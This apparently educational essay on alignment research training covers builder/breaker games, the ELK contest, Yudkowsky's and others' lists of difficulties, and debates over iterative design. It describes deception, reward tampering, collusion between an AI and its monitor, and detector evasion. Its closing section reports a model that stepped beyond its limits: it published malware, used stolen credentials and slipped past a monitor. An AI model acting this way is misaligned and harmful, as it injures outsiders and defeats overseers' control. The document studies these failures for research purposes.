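Several entries contained ideas that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. This suggests that outsiders can learn within a couple of months to reason as ARC does. It also suggests that the exercise leads people to the same few ideas, which is a worry if ARC has framed the problem wrongly. The rules made this convergence more likely, because every entry had to address ARC's existing counterexamples.

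In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress on ELK or know clearly why it was hard. The problem is still open, and in 2026 researchers at Anthropic used it as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works on the more basic question of how to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. One of its researchers wrote in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that progress had sped up once ARC chose a more concrete goal, which is to learn more about a network's outputs by analysing the network than by running it on random inputs.

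Paul Christiano, the first author of the ELK report, returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks that if ARC's approach fails, it may well find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC's new work could still help with the problem posed in the ELK report, because a good explanation of a model might reveal that it gives truthful answers only when its inputs look like training.

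The Alignment Research Center has also launched a new public contest to improve its methods for estimating what randomly generated networks will do. Entrants should get clearer feedback than in 2022 because anyone can compare an estimate with the network's actual outputs.

### Playing on the whole problem

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth describes having about 15 MATS participants play a similar game in summer 2022, but covering all of alignment. In one shared document, they listed strategies, how each would fail, how to patch the failures, how the patches would fail, and so on. He called this the "game tree of alignment". He found the result delightfully chaotic, but many participants complained that it was unmanageable.

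When the tree gets too big, the players look for problems that recur in many branches. Suppose one branch starts by training an AI on human ratings, which fails when the raters can't tell good work from bad. Someone adds a second AI to criticise the first, but now the raters can't tell which AI is right. Another branch adds sensors to check the results, and the AI fakes the readings. These different patches all rely on people recognising a bad outcome when they see the evidence for it.

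Wentworth hoped that newcomers would find such bottlenecks without first wasting years on less valuable problems. As evidence, he pointed out that Christiano had spent years on what Wentworth considers dead ends, then reached what Wentworth considers the right subproblem within months of adopting builder/breaker. But Christiano may have learned a lot in those years, and Wentworth was judging the result by his own view of the hard part.

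Another researcher published a version that you can do mostly alone. You write down a plan for avoiding catastrophe from advanced AI, add detail until you find a serious flaw, and then try to fix it. The researcher's example starts with building an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions and never acts. The first flaw is that six months later a competitor might build an AI that does act, and the plan doesn't explain how the oracle would prevent a disaster. The builder then adds that the oracle will predict which arguments would persuade competitors to stop. The breaker can now ask what happens if competitors ignore the arguments, or how anyone would check the predictions.

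If you can't think of a plan, you can write down how you expect things to go wrong and look for a fix. If you can't break a plan, you can ask how a clever human in the AI's position would get around it, as a commenter on the exercise suggested. If that doesn't work, you can imagine that the human thinks ten times as fast and can make ten copies of themselves.

tsvibt also wants beginners to work mainly on full plans. In his advice to people tackling the core problems, tsvibt recommends breaking about five of them, doing something else for a while, and then breaking more. He thinks people should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. Someone who studies only components, he warns, won't learn about "shell games".

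tsvibt (2022), in *Shell games*, explains the term with a medieval design for a perpetual motion machine. Weights on one side of a wheel sit further from the centre, so they pull harder and keep the wheel turning. When a sceptic asks what moves the weights outwards, the inventor replies that they slide sideways, which takes almost no energy. The sceptic asks how they get back in, and the inventor adds a ramp at the bottom. But the ramp pushes against the wheel and slows it down. Each answer sounds reasonable by itself, because the inventor has always moved the missing work to a part that the sceptic isn't looking at.

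An alignment plan can hide its difficulty in the same way. Suppose a plan combines many AI components, each too weak to do harm, into a system that can do research no human could. A breaker who examines the components one at a time will find them all safe. But somewhere the combined system has to work out how to have large effects on the world, and the plan is safe only if that process is safe. tsvibt recommends asking when and how the system does its superhuman work, where it gets new understanding, what determines the direction it pushes the world, and how much depends on human judgement.

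The analogy is limited because alignment theorists have no equivalent of conservation of energy, which lets a physicist reject the wheel before finding the mistake. tsvibt also allows that a good plan might not have fixed answers to these questions. He compares such a plan to a building that stands even though different beams carry the load depending on where people put things inside. An unanswered question shows that the plan is incomplete, but the breaker still needs to find a case in which it fails.

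The ELK game covers only one component of the problem, so tsvibt would presumably not start a beginner there. But because the game is narrow, everyone can agree whether the reporter lied about the diamond. It is much harder to agree that a plan for the whole of alignment has failed. Abram Demski, who has also written about builder/breaker, recommends playing it on the whole problem for a while before choosing a part to focus on. This order seems sensible for a junior theorist, who can then use the narrow game to learn what a precise counterexample looks like.

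### Assuming the difficulty away

People find it easier to break someone else's plan than to notice what their own takes for granted. Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, runs an exercise in noticing these assumptions with the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn how a level works by moving things around. In Arnold's exercise, they write out a complete plan just from looking at the level and give each step a probability. They then try to solve the level on their first attempt.

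Arnold tried this with three junior alignment researchers, one at a time. Each thought the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, gave that assumption about a 70% chance, and acted on it. When it turned out to be false, they chose another with about the same confidence, though one of them eventually went down to 60%. All nine of their predictions were wrong. If nine independent assumptions each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all nine would be false is 0.3⁹, or about one in 50,000.

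A later group included more experienced people and seemed to do better. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had expected to. A third gave each of three plans about a 50% chance of working and kept being surprised by where the mistakes were.

The habit is more reasonable in a puzzle than in research. *Baba Is You* levels have solutions, so if every other approach fails, the doubtful assumption must be true. The players mistakenly thought they had ruled out the other approaches. An alignment researcher who reasons this way makes a second mistake by assuming that the problem has a solution they can reach, which nobody has guaranteed. One commenter suggested including some unsolvable levels and letting players submit a proof that a level can't be solved. That would be a better test for theorists, who need to know when to give up on an approach.

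Another commenter thought the results could equally count against pessimists, since people who reason badly about unfamiliar situations may also be wrong that AI will be disastrous. Someone replied that plans are especially fragile because they need many things to go right. A plan with ten necessary steps, each with a 70% chance of going right, has a 2.8% chance of working (0.7¹⁰). The reply holds if every mistake is fatal and the steps are independent, which is roughly what people who compare alignment to computer security believe.

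Arnold accepted that the exercise should also make people doubt theoretical plans to get the hard part right on the first try, so it doesn't clearly support sending newcomers straight to the hard part. But it does give them a quick and impartial verdict, which builder/breaker doesn't. In a debate about a future AI, a confident builder can keep insisting that an assumption is 70% likely.

### When breaking goes too far

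A good breaker can also do harm. Alex Turner complained that builder/breaker encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are considering only a tiny, contorted set of the possible solutions. In Turner's example, the builder proposes rewarding an AI for approaching diamonds, and the breaker objects that the AI might come to value the reward itself and tamper with it.

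Turner thought this might not happen if the AI had first learned by predicting and imitating, because it wouldn't yet model its own training in detail. The early rewards might instead strengthen its interest in diamonds. Turner wasn't sure, but believed that experiments on current networks could reduce the uncertainty. Someone who takes the objection as decisive won't run those experiments and will start designing a complicated scheme to prevent tampering.

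Demski replied that the builder can make Turner's argument and can run the experiment as the next move. Turner agreed that the complaint was about how people tend to play the game. They still disagreed about how much one can learn about a highly capable network from a small one. That disagreement matters more than the rules, because a breaker who distrusts all evidence from current systems can reject any experimental reply.

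Demski also thought an outsider could easily conclude from the field's arguments that researchers are confident AI systems will tamper with their rewards. The breaker claims only that the proposed training doesn't rule out tampering. A plan that relied on the AI tampering would be about as bad as one that relied on it not tampering. Beginners are likely to make the same mistake if they see a danger in dozens of counterexamples and never have to say how likely it is.

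Wentworth's point about robustness also applies here, because an improbable counterexample can be important if it represents a broad class of failures. The transistor effect in the vault may never occur, but it represents any case where the AI understands something that people don't. A counterexample that depends on a peculiarity of one camera is less important because it represents few other failures.

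In a less demanding version of the game, the builder claims only that a plan will probably work and lists the assumptions behind that claim. The breaker then looks for an assumption that is less likely to be true than the builder thinks. This version takes longer and produces more arguments, but it gives beginners practice at estimating probabilities, which the worst-case game does not.

### Whether it improves judgement

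There is little evidence that these exercises help anyone choose better problems. One of several people who reviewed the ELK report in a LessWrong retrospective had entered the contest soon after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety. This reviewer wrote that most of the value came from seeing builder/breaker in action, and that working out why a particular strategy might produce a dishonest model had also helped them understand alignment. Another reviewer praised the report highly but had given up after a few pages. People who got nothing from ELK had less reason to write a review, and understanding a problem better doesn't necessarily lead people to choose better projects.

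Wentworth's estimate that his training saved participants about three years is even weaker evidence for builder/breaker. He based it on the quality of their project ideas. The training also included exercises in writing, designing experiments and turning intuitions into conjectures, and several days of building shoulder advisors, so even if the figure is right, nobody knows how much of the gain came from breaking plans. Wentworth wrote in *MATS Models* that he had no idea whether the workshops taught the skills in a lasting way.

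Like Wentworth's estimate, the reviews had no control group. A programme could create one by teaching builder/breaker to a random half of its fellows, then having all of them assess the same unfamiliar plans before the other half is taught. Some of the plans should be free of the usual flaws, so that fellows lose marks for reporting reward tampering where there is none.

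## Published lists of core difficulties as a curriculum

Someone who plays builder/breaker alone will spend much of the time rediscovering objections that others published years ago, so reading those objections first is quicker. Some researchers have listed what makes alignment hard, while AI developers and governments publish lists of projects they want someone to take on. A newcomer may hear both called "open problems", but they will learn mostly why plans fail from the first kind and how to start a project from the second.

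### Yudkowsky's list

The best-known list of difficulties is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He had tried several times to organise the material and failed, so he published it as 43 numbered points, which he called "individual rants".

The first nine points explain why Yudkowsky expects a misaligned AGI to kill everyone, and why people can't escape the problem by building only weak systems. Points 10 to 36 are technical and cover how to make alignment learned in safe conditions hold in dangerous ones, outer and inner alignment, understanding what happens inside a network, and a few schemes that he thinks can't work. The last seven are about the field, which he thinks is making no real progress.

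Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard of success in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" is lower than many readers expect. He would settle for an AGI that carries out one "pivotal act", a task big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system, with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for proofs or perfect values, so a newcomer who replies that alignment needn't be perfect hasn't yet disagreed with him. He also thinks alignment is possible, and guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He argues that they won't find the textbook's simple methods in time.

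The need for a pivotal act is a more promising point to dispute. One reader pointed out that many researchers expect dangerous AI to develop gradually, with smaller disasters along the way, so no single project would have to save the world quickly. If those researchers are right, some plans that Yudkowsky dismisses as too weak might be enough.

Point 27 is about using a detector of bad intentions in training. Suppose developers train 100 models, ten of which are planning something harmful, and a detector catches nine of the ten. If the developers discard those nine, only one harmful model remains among 91. That is progress, but the detector now finds no problems because it can't catch the harmful model that is left. Yudkowsky expects that training a single model against a detector will likewise remove some bad thoughts and make others harder to detect.

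In point 24, Yudkowsky warns against confusing two approaches. Developers could try to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, and so never needs correcting. Or they could build a corrigible one, which accepts correction even though its values are somewhat wrong. He thinks the first target is too complicated to hit on the first try, and the second is difficult because almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to avoid being stopped. He compares instilling corrigibility to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. Someone who switches between the approaches can seem to avoid both difficulties. When asked why the AI would let people shut it down, they say it will share our values, and when asked how it will learn our values, they say we can always shut it down and fix it.

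In point 41 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that reading the list can't make somebody a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write it without prompting. He also guarantees that some of his analysis is mistaken. A mentor could have newcomers write their own lists before reading his, then compare them and look for his mistakes. But one reader complained that most people would instead conclude from the list that they should keep quiet if they think they have a solution, because they aren't Yudkowsky.

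### One difficulty, many plans

In his post on various plans, Soares teaches by testing each one against the same difficulty. The post before it, *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that working out how to aim an AGI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it.

One of the plans came from Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who answered Soares in their own words. They wanted an AI's goals to update whenever its picture of the world becomes more detailed. To work on this, they used images of faces with words written on them. In the labelled images, the word always matched the expression, so a classifier could learn to go by either. The unlabelled images included mismatches, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". The algorithm should detect that two features fit the labels and prompt a person to say which one matters.

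Soares thought having a system ask for clarification was worth doing, and that it would be embarrassing not to try. But asking only helps to choose between goals that developers already know how to give a system. He saw nothing in the plan that would keep a far more capable system pursuing the chosen goal. He therefore thought it might add a little safety if somebody else solved the hard bit.

Armstrong started there because, after many years in the area, he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, at least for now, and that practical experiments would produce the next theoretical insights. Soares's method can't test that claim because it involves judging a plan by what the plan would achieve if it succeeded, and an experiment run to find out what to try next will usually fail.

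By Soares's rough count, four or five approaches addressed part of the difficulty, two might help slightly, and at least nine avoided it or assumed it away. Even similar proposals could be classified differently. Wentworth and the engineer Eric Drexler had both proposed studying how to represent concepts. Soares thought Wentworth's proposal addressed the difficulty because it might help people understand the concepts of a very capable system, while Drexler's avoided it because it would help people make do with weaker systems.

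Soares had put Owen Cotton-Barratt's work on truthful AI in the last group. Cotton-Barratt replied that it was never meant to solve the hard part. He hoped it would leave society better prepared and draw in talented people who weren't thinking about alignment. He accepted that Soares could criticise him for not working on the hard part, but not for missing the point. A newcomer who copies Soares's method should therefore find out what a plan is meant to do before testing it.

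Another commenter had designed an agent that provably won't try to kill everyone if you set one parameter high enough. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true one, and the agent would need far too much computation to run. The commenter was baffled that the design was missing from Soares's post, from a well-known curriculum, and from another researcher's list of promising ideas. Someone who learned the field from those three sources would not have known the design existed.

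### Lists that recruit people to projects

In 2025 Anthropic's Alignment Science team published a list of research problems for researchers who wanted to do work now that developers would find useful later. Team members described problems they thought were important, and the team sorted the answers into categories. They called the list a "tasting menu" because it was neither complete nor a description of the team's own plans.

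One of the problems is how to train a model when the grader makes mistakes that the model can exploit. This is close to the difficulty in the ELK game, where the human simulator matched the raters' errors. Anthropic suggests studying it with an experiment. The researcher starts with a task that has known answers, such as arithmetic, and deliberately corrupts the marking, for example by giving full marks to any wrong answer that ends in 7. The researcher explains the flaw to the model, trains it on the corrupted marks using a method meant to improve supervision, and then scores it against the correct answers. If the model gives many wrong answers ending in 7, the method has failed.

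Some items are less concrete. Anthropic also wants to know whether models have goals or preferences of their own, and admits that many such questions are vague or ill-defined.

The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a more systematic way of finding problems. It sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and looks for gaps in it. The team then tries to state each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science.

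UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, one part of the agenda, includes a good example. Researchers have proved that one form of debate between AI systems will give honest answers in all but a small fraction ε of cases. If ε is one in 10,000 and a system takes a million actions, the proof still allows 100 bad ones, and one might be enough for a disaster. AISI therefore asks whether anyone can restrict what the system can do in those cases. Each topic comes with a summary, an explanation of why it matters, problems people have already worked on, questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work, and suggested reading.

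AISI also offered grants from a fund of about £27 million, and 60 projects in eight countries received the first of them in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund has since closed to applications, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that AISI deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates, so the agenda isn't a ranking of what matters most.

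| List | What counts as a problem | Whether an item comes with a first step |
|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | A reason to expect a whole class of plans to fail | No |
| Soares | One difficulty that a plan leaves unsolved | No |
| Anthropic | A question whose answer would help developers make future systems safe | Often, usually an experiment |
| UK AISI | A gap in a safety argument or a theory, stated for specialists | Usually a narrow question with papers to read |

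The same difficulty can appear in both kinds of list. In point 35, Yudkowsky objects to using one untrusted AI to check another's designs because the two could agree to share the proceeds if the checker lets a dangerous design through. He argues that sufficiently capable systems could do this by reasoning about each other's code. Anthropic also worries that an AI and its monitor might collude, and suggests paraphrasing the first AI's output before the monitor sees it. Paraphrasing would disrupt hidden messages, but the systems Yudkowsky describes don't need to send any. A newcomer who reads only Anthropic's list would find a good project but not learn where it might fail, and with only Yudkowsky's list they might never ask whether the first few generations of dangerous systems could cooperate in this way.

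By Hamming's standard, most of Yudkowsky's points aren't important problems yet, because they come without a way to attack them. But a list limited to problems that people know how to start on will leave out the other difficulties, and its readers won't be able to tell that anything is missing.

### What courses assign

Introductory courses mostly follow the second pattern. BlueDot Impact, which has trained over 10,000 people since 2022, runs a free 30-hour course called *Technical AI Safety*. BlueDot promises researchers a map of the major open problems so they can see which ones suit their skills. After an opening unit on the technical challenge, the course covers ways of training safer models, detecting danger, understanding networks and limiting harm. Participants finish by each writing a one-page plan.

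TAISI, a group in Toronto, used an almost exact copy of a BlueDot alignment course for its autumn 2025 fellowship, so BlueDot's choices also shape what people learn elsewhere. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a summer reading group run by MAIA, a student organisation at MIT, spends more time on difficulties, with a week each on outer alignment, inner alignment and threat models before techniques. The course described in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) concentrates on measurement and scale, because AI researchers have repeatedly improved whatever they could measure.

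None of these courses uses Yudkowsky's or Soares's list as its framework, though a facilitator can still assign *AGI Ruin* in a week on threat models. In winter 2023–24, MATS made *AGI Ruin* optional reading for its strategy discussions and required Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. MATS thought both were good, but recommended the reply to anyone who would read only one. The reply was shorter, at 22 minutes rather than 36, and readers would see that experts disagreed. But they would also first encounter Yudkowsky's arguments as told by someone who rejects some of them. One discussion question was how research priorities should change depending on which of the two is right, which is a better use of a list than memorising it.

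### Whether anyone can learn the difficulties from a list

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026) praises *AGI Ruin* but calls lists like it eclectic. It looks for a single principle that generates the items, and takes the failure of so many different proposals as a sign that one may exist. Its candidate is that competent systems tend to interfere with attempts to correct them. A commenter replied that there are several core problems and linked to a partial list.

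The right principle would be more useful than a list, if someone found it. Several of Yudkowsky's points, including the one about detectors, are cases of training hard against an imperfect measurement. A newcomer who notices this can predict trouble with a measurement Yudkowsky never mentions. But a false principle does more damage than a false item on a list, because everything derived from it is suspect.

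tsvibt makes a more radical objection. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he tells newcomers that they can't go and read what the problems are: "There's no list." He thinks the field has failed even to state its problems well, and that nobody can get the understanding they need by reading. Yet he recommends *AGI Ruin* in the same section, and mentions a compressed list of core challenges that he wrote himself, though he expects it to be of little use to beginners. He isn't quite contradicting himself, since he allows people to take inspiration from what others have written. *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* gives him some support. Its author set out to match every research agenda to the field's open problems, and found it easy to collect the agendas but hardest to name the problems.

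Lists also tend to give conclusions without the reasons for them. Soares offered his post to show his thinking, not to make a full argument. In point 23, Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown, and he doesn't describe the attempts there. A newcomer who knows only that MIRI failed can't tell whether a new proposal repeats one of those attempts.

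Items on these lists also go out of date. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea what was going on inside large neural networks. MAIA's group now spends part of a week on tools that partly reveal it. His more important question was whether such tools could show that a system was planning to kill people, and a reader in 2026 has to look elsewhere for the answer.

Lists are still worth reading, but these problems are reasons to read them carefully. Newcomers often reinvent old ideas, as most entrants to the ELK contest did. Someone who thinks of having AIs check each other can find the objection about collusion in a list within a few minutes, then spend the next month working out whether it holds.

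A mentor could also ask a fellow to turn a difficulty from one list into a project like those on another. To study Yudkowsky's point 27, the fellow could give a small model a known bad habit and train it against a detector of that habit. A separate test, not used in training, would then measure how much of the habit has gone and how much the detector now misses. Repeating this with larger models would show whether the share the detector misses grows. The fellow would still have to argue about what happens in systems far more capable than those tested, but would know much better what Yudkowsky's point depends on.

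## Whether research must help where trial and error fails

Training small models against a detector and then measuring what the detector misses is learning by trial and error. Most engineers work this way. They build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and repeat. Wentworth calls this *iterative design*, and in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) he argues that alignment researchers should concentrate on the cases where it won't work. He wrote the essay partly because Richard Ngo had doubted that he understood people who value incremental experiments.

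By a "world" Wentworth means a way the future might turn out. His argument has three steps:

1. In worlds where iterative design works for alignment, people probably survive anyway, because developers see the problems and fix them.
2. Research therefore changes the outcome mainly in worlds where iterative design fails.
3. So researchers should judge a project by whether it would help in those worlds.

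Much of the argument depends on the word "anyway". If iterative design works only because researchers spend years making it work, their research changes the outcome in those cases too.

### How trial and error can fail

Wentworth starts with two familiar dangers. One is a sudden jump in capabilities. Developers might test an off switch on a system that can't copy itself to another computer, then find that the next training run has produced one that can. They needed a design that worked the first time. The other is deception, where a system behaves well in tests because it expects developers to retrain it otherwise, so they see nothing to fix. He counts these among the most immediately dangerous failures but thinks other failures are more robust.

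Problems can also become hidden without anyone intending it. In Wentworth's example, a software executive pays developers when fewer error messages reach the dashboard and docks their pay when more do. The developers stop reporting errors, so the program fails silently. Customers are no better off, and the executive can no longer see what needs fixing.

Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings, has the same effect. It fixes some faults but favours any that the raters systematically overlook, even in a model too weak to plan a deception, so he calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes. That seems too strong, because developers can look for the overlooked faults with tests they keep out of training.

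Organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that killing everyone was hard with twentieth-century technology.

Trial and error sometimes fails because nobody knows what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage, and the generator works perfectly. The design could easily be turned into a bomb, but they share the plans online without asking about that. More testing of the generator would not have led them to ask.

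They could ask the AI which questions to ask, but they would have to be able to check its answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy prepare gunpowder in what looks like a strange ritual with dung. One AI warns that the powder will explode, and another says the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and listening to them debate wouldn't help much.

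Wentworth takes his last failure mode for iterative design, getting what you measure, from Christiano. You can learn how to get Bob to vote for Alice by trying different arguments and counting which ones work. But you can't learn by trial and error how to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because successful manipulation would look like success. Wentworth considers this the main reason to expect iterative design to fail for alignment. In other fields people usually know what they want, but in alignment, working that out is a central part of the problem.

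### Using the test on a project

Suppose a junior theorist hopes to prove that a new method can learn what raters want from half as many ratings. A mentor could use Wentworth's test to show that the project would do little good whether or not the ratings are reliable. If they are reliable, an AI company can see its models improving and already wants cheaper training, so it would probably find such a method itself. If the raters systematically miss a fault, the new method would need only half as many ratings to teach the model to exploit their mistake.

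The theorist could instead ask which mistakes by raters can't be detected from the ratings. Developers could use the answer to see where they need some other check. This would help with hidden problems but not with a sudden jump in capabilities, which is fine because a project doesn't have to help with every failure.

A clever fellow can defend almost any project by describing a world in which it saves everyone, so the mentor also has to ask how likely that world is and how much the project would help in it.

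### When the conclusion follows

Those two questions fit into a formula for the value of a project:

value = Σ p(w) × Δs(w)

Here p(w) is the probability of world w, and Δs(w) is how much the project raises the chance that people survive in that world. The sum runs over all worlds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that iterative design works in 60% of worlds and fails in 40%. Without the project, people have a 95% chance of surviving where it works and a 10% chance where it fails. Even a perfect project could add only 5 percentage points where iteration works, or 3 points overall (0.6 × 5). Where iteration fails, it could add 90 points, or 36 overall (0.4 × 90). The strength of Wentworth's argument is that the potential gain is twelve times as large in the worlds where iteration fails.

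But one theorist will achieve only a tiny part of either. The table compares some possible projects by their effects on survival, in percentage points. These effects are again invented.

| Project | Gain where iteration works | Gain where iteration fails | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training for current models | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Theory that makes some progress | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
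| Theory that makes very little progress | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The theorist should follow Wentworth's advice in the second row but not in the third, so tractability matters here too. Wentworth's own examples suggest that progress may be close to impossible in worlds where trial and error fails. If the lord can't tell good advice from bad, for example, it is hard to see how a researcher could help him.

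People also object that worlds don't divide neatly into those where trial and error works and those where it fails. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) includes a graph by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that shows different levels of alignment difficulty. If difficulty is a range, research might move the point at which trial and error stops working. Suppose a project makes hidden faults easier to see, which moves one percentage point of probability from worlds where trial and error fails to worlds where it works. The project is then worth 0.01 × (95 − 10) = 0.85 points, over four times as much as the best project in the table.

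Wentworth can fit this into his argument by sorting worlds by what would have happened without the project. The project then saves one in forty of the failing worlds, and its value is still 0.85 points. But if this counts as helping where iteration fails, his test no longer rules out much of the work on current models, because a lot of that work tries to make faults visible.

Iterating also takes time and money. Developers may have to delay a product, repeat a training run or pay people to look for faults that no customer has reported. If they don't, people could die in a world where iteration would have worked. Wentworth replies that commercial incentives already lead companies to iterate, since they want products that do what customers expect. He qualified this in a comment on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (Harms, 2025), saying that market feedback can work if a reasonable share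 of customers can recognise problems. Somebody else has to pay to look for the faults that customers can't recognise.

### Yunna and an 11% chance

Max Harms wrote that post in October 2025, after Wentworth criticised his proposal for making AI systems corrigible. Both think that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence by careful iteration would probably fail. Harms calls the attempt reckless but, unlike Wentworth, isn't sure it would fail.

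Harms makes the question concrete with Yunna, an AI from his novel *Red Heart*. Yunna has about ten trillion parameters and can run as thousands of cooperating copies, roughly like a thousand very fast people with IQs of 150. She thinks in ordinary language that people can read. Her developers control how many copies run, follow the strictest security practices, study her internal workings and set traps for misbehaviour. She answers to one wise and cautious man, and her training rewards her for shutting down when told to and for reporting any copy that suggests scheming.

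Yunna's training data contains mistakes, so she has learned a slightly wrong idea of corrigibility. Harms asks whether her developers could correct it before it causes a disaster, and considers how each of Wentworth's failures might happen. For example, one copy of Yunna might pass another an idea that suddenly makes all of them cleverer. Or Yunna might enjoy explaining how corrigible she is, and gradually manipulate people without realising it.

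Harms then groups the dangers into three and estimates the chance of getting past each:

- 75% for sudden jumps in capability
- 50% for deception and hidden problems
- 30% for confusion about what corrigibility is and how to measure it.

Multiplying these gives 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He describes the estimate as thinking out loud and asks whether he has left out a category. Another danger with even odds would cut the result to under 6%. He also treats the dangers as independent, though a team careful enough to catch deception may also be better at noticing a jump. If the dangers overlapped as much as possible, the chance of success would be 30%. All of this assumes an unusually good starting point, without politics or a race between companies.

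If Harms is about right, extra effort would help most with confusion. Raising the chance of getting past it from 30% to 40% would raise the total to 15%. Ten more points on sudden jumps would raise the total to only 12.75%, and ten more on deception to 13.5%. So a defence of iteration can still lead a junior theorist to conceptual work on corrigibility. Harms is fairly hopeful about that work because he thinks corrigibility is a much simpler target than human values. He also thinks sceptical philosophers could learn something from Yunna's writing on it, after other systems had paraphrased the text to remove any subtle persuasion.

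### Whether behaviour shows what a system wants

Harms expected Yunna to search her own mind for schemes. Wentworth objected that training can reward her only for producing text that *sounds* like the result of such a search. Faking the search might be easier than doing it. People and current models already settle on an answer and then invent a story about how they reached it.

Harms replied with the example of a student who learns algebra to earn cookies. The student might be cheating or have memorised a few tricks, but a teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles. Each success is some evidence that the student understands. Behaviour can also reveal motives. If a beaver builds a dam over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, you learn something about what it wants.

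Unlike a beaver, Yunna might know that she is being tested. Harms suggested isolating a few copies of her and trying to convince them that nobody was watching. He granted that this would never work perfectly, but thought it would still give evidence.

How strongly passing a test supports the claim that a system is corrigible depends on how often a system faking corrigibility would pass. Suppose you think a system is equally likely to be corrigible or faking, and a corrigible system passes your test 99% of the time. A pass raises your confidence that the system is corrigible from 50% to only 50.3% if a faker passes 98% of the time, but to 66% if a faker passes half the time.

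Wentworth doubts that people know these figures well enough to use them. He thinks people who measure something easy in place of something hard are usually wrong about how the two are related, and are as likely to change their minds in the wrong direction as in the right one, so they would do better to ignore the easy measurement. That is a strong claim to make about all behaviour, because a failed test is much harder to dismiss than a pass. In the example with a 50% chance that the system is faking, a failure would raise that chance to 98%.

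### What developers saw in 2026

Developers saw plenty of failures in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had reached real organisations' systems during three cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the internet connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

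According to a longer assessment that Anthropic published in September, the company's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

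Anthropic had also misjudged the cause. In July it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points in the incident and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model had reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion, and that the company should not have relied on the model's account of its beliefs.

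Wentworth could cite this as a case of people trusting an easy measurement that misled them. But the researchers discovered their mistake largely by running more experiments on behaviour, as Harms would have recommended. The models never tried to hide what they had done, so trial and error should have been able to catch these problems, and it did, but only after the models had harmed outsiders.

The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a separate AI system that reads transcripts and flags dangerous actions. After reading Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor concluded that everything was simulated and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about half when researchers removed that reasoning. This failure resembles Wentworth's hidden problem, although nobody had trained the model to fool the monitor.

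It is less clear whether developers have fixed the fault. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the situation was simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would act on the real internet.

In a similar incident during UK AISI's own tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models again behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that they were being tested.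 If they detected the test, their improvement is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

The September assessment also weakens Wentworth's reply about commercial incentives, because concern for customers had helped Anthropic choose the worse of two versions of Mythos 5. One version practised on tasks designed to teach it when to stop, such as an impossible task that rewarded it for giving up honestly. The version without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

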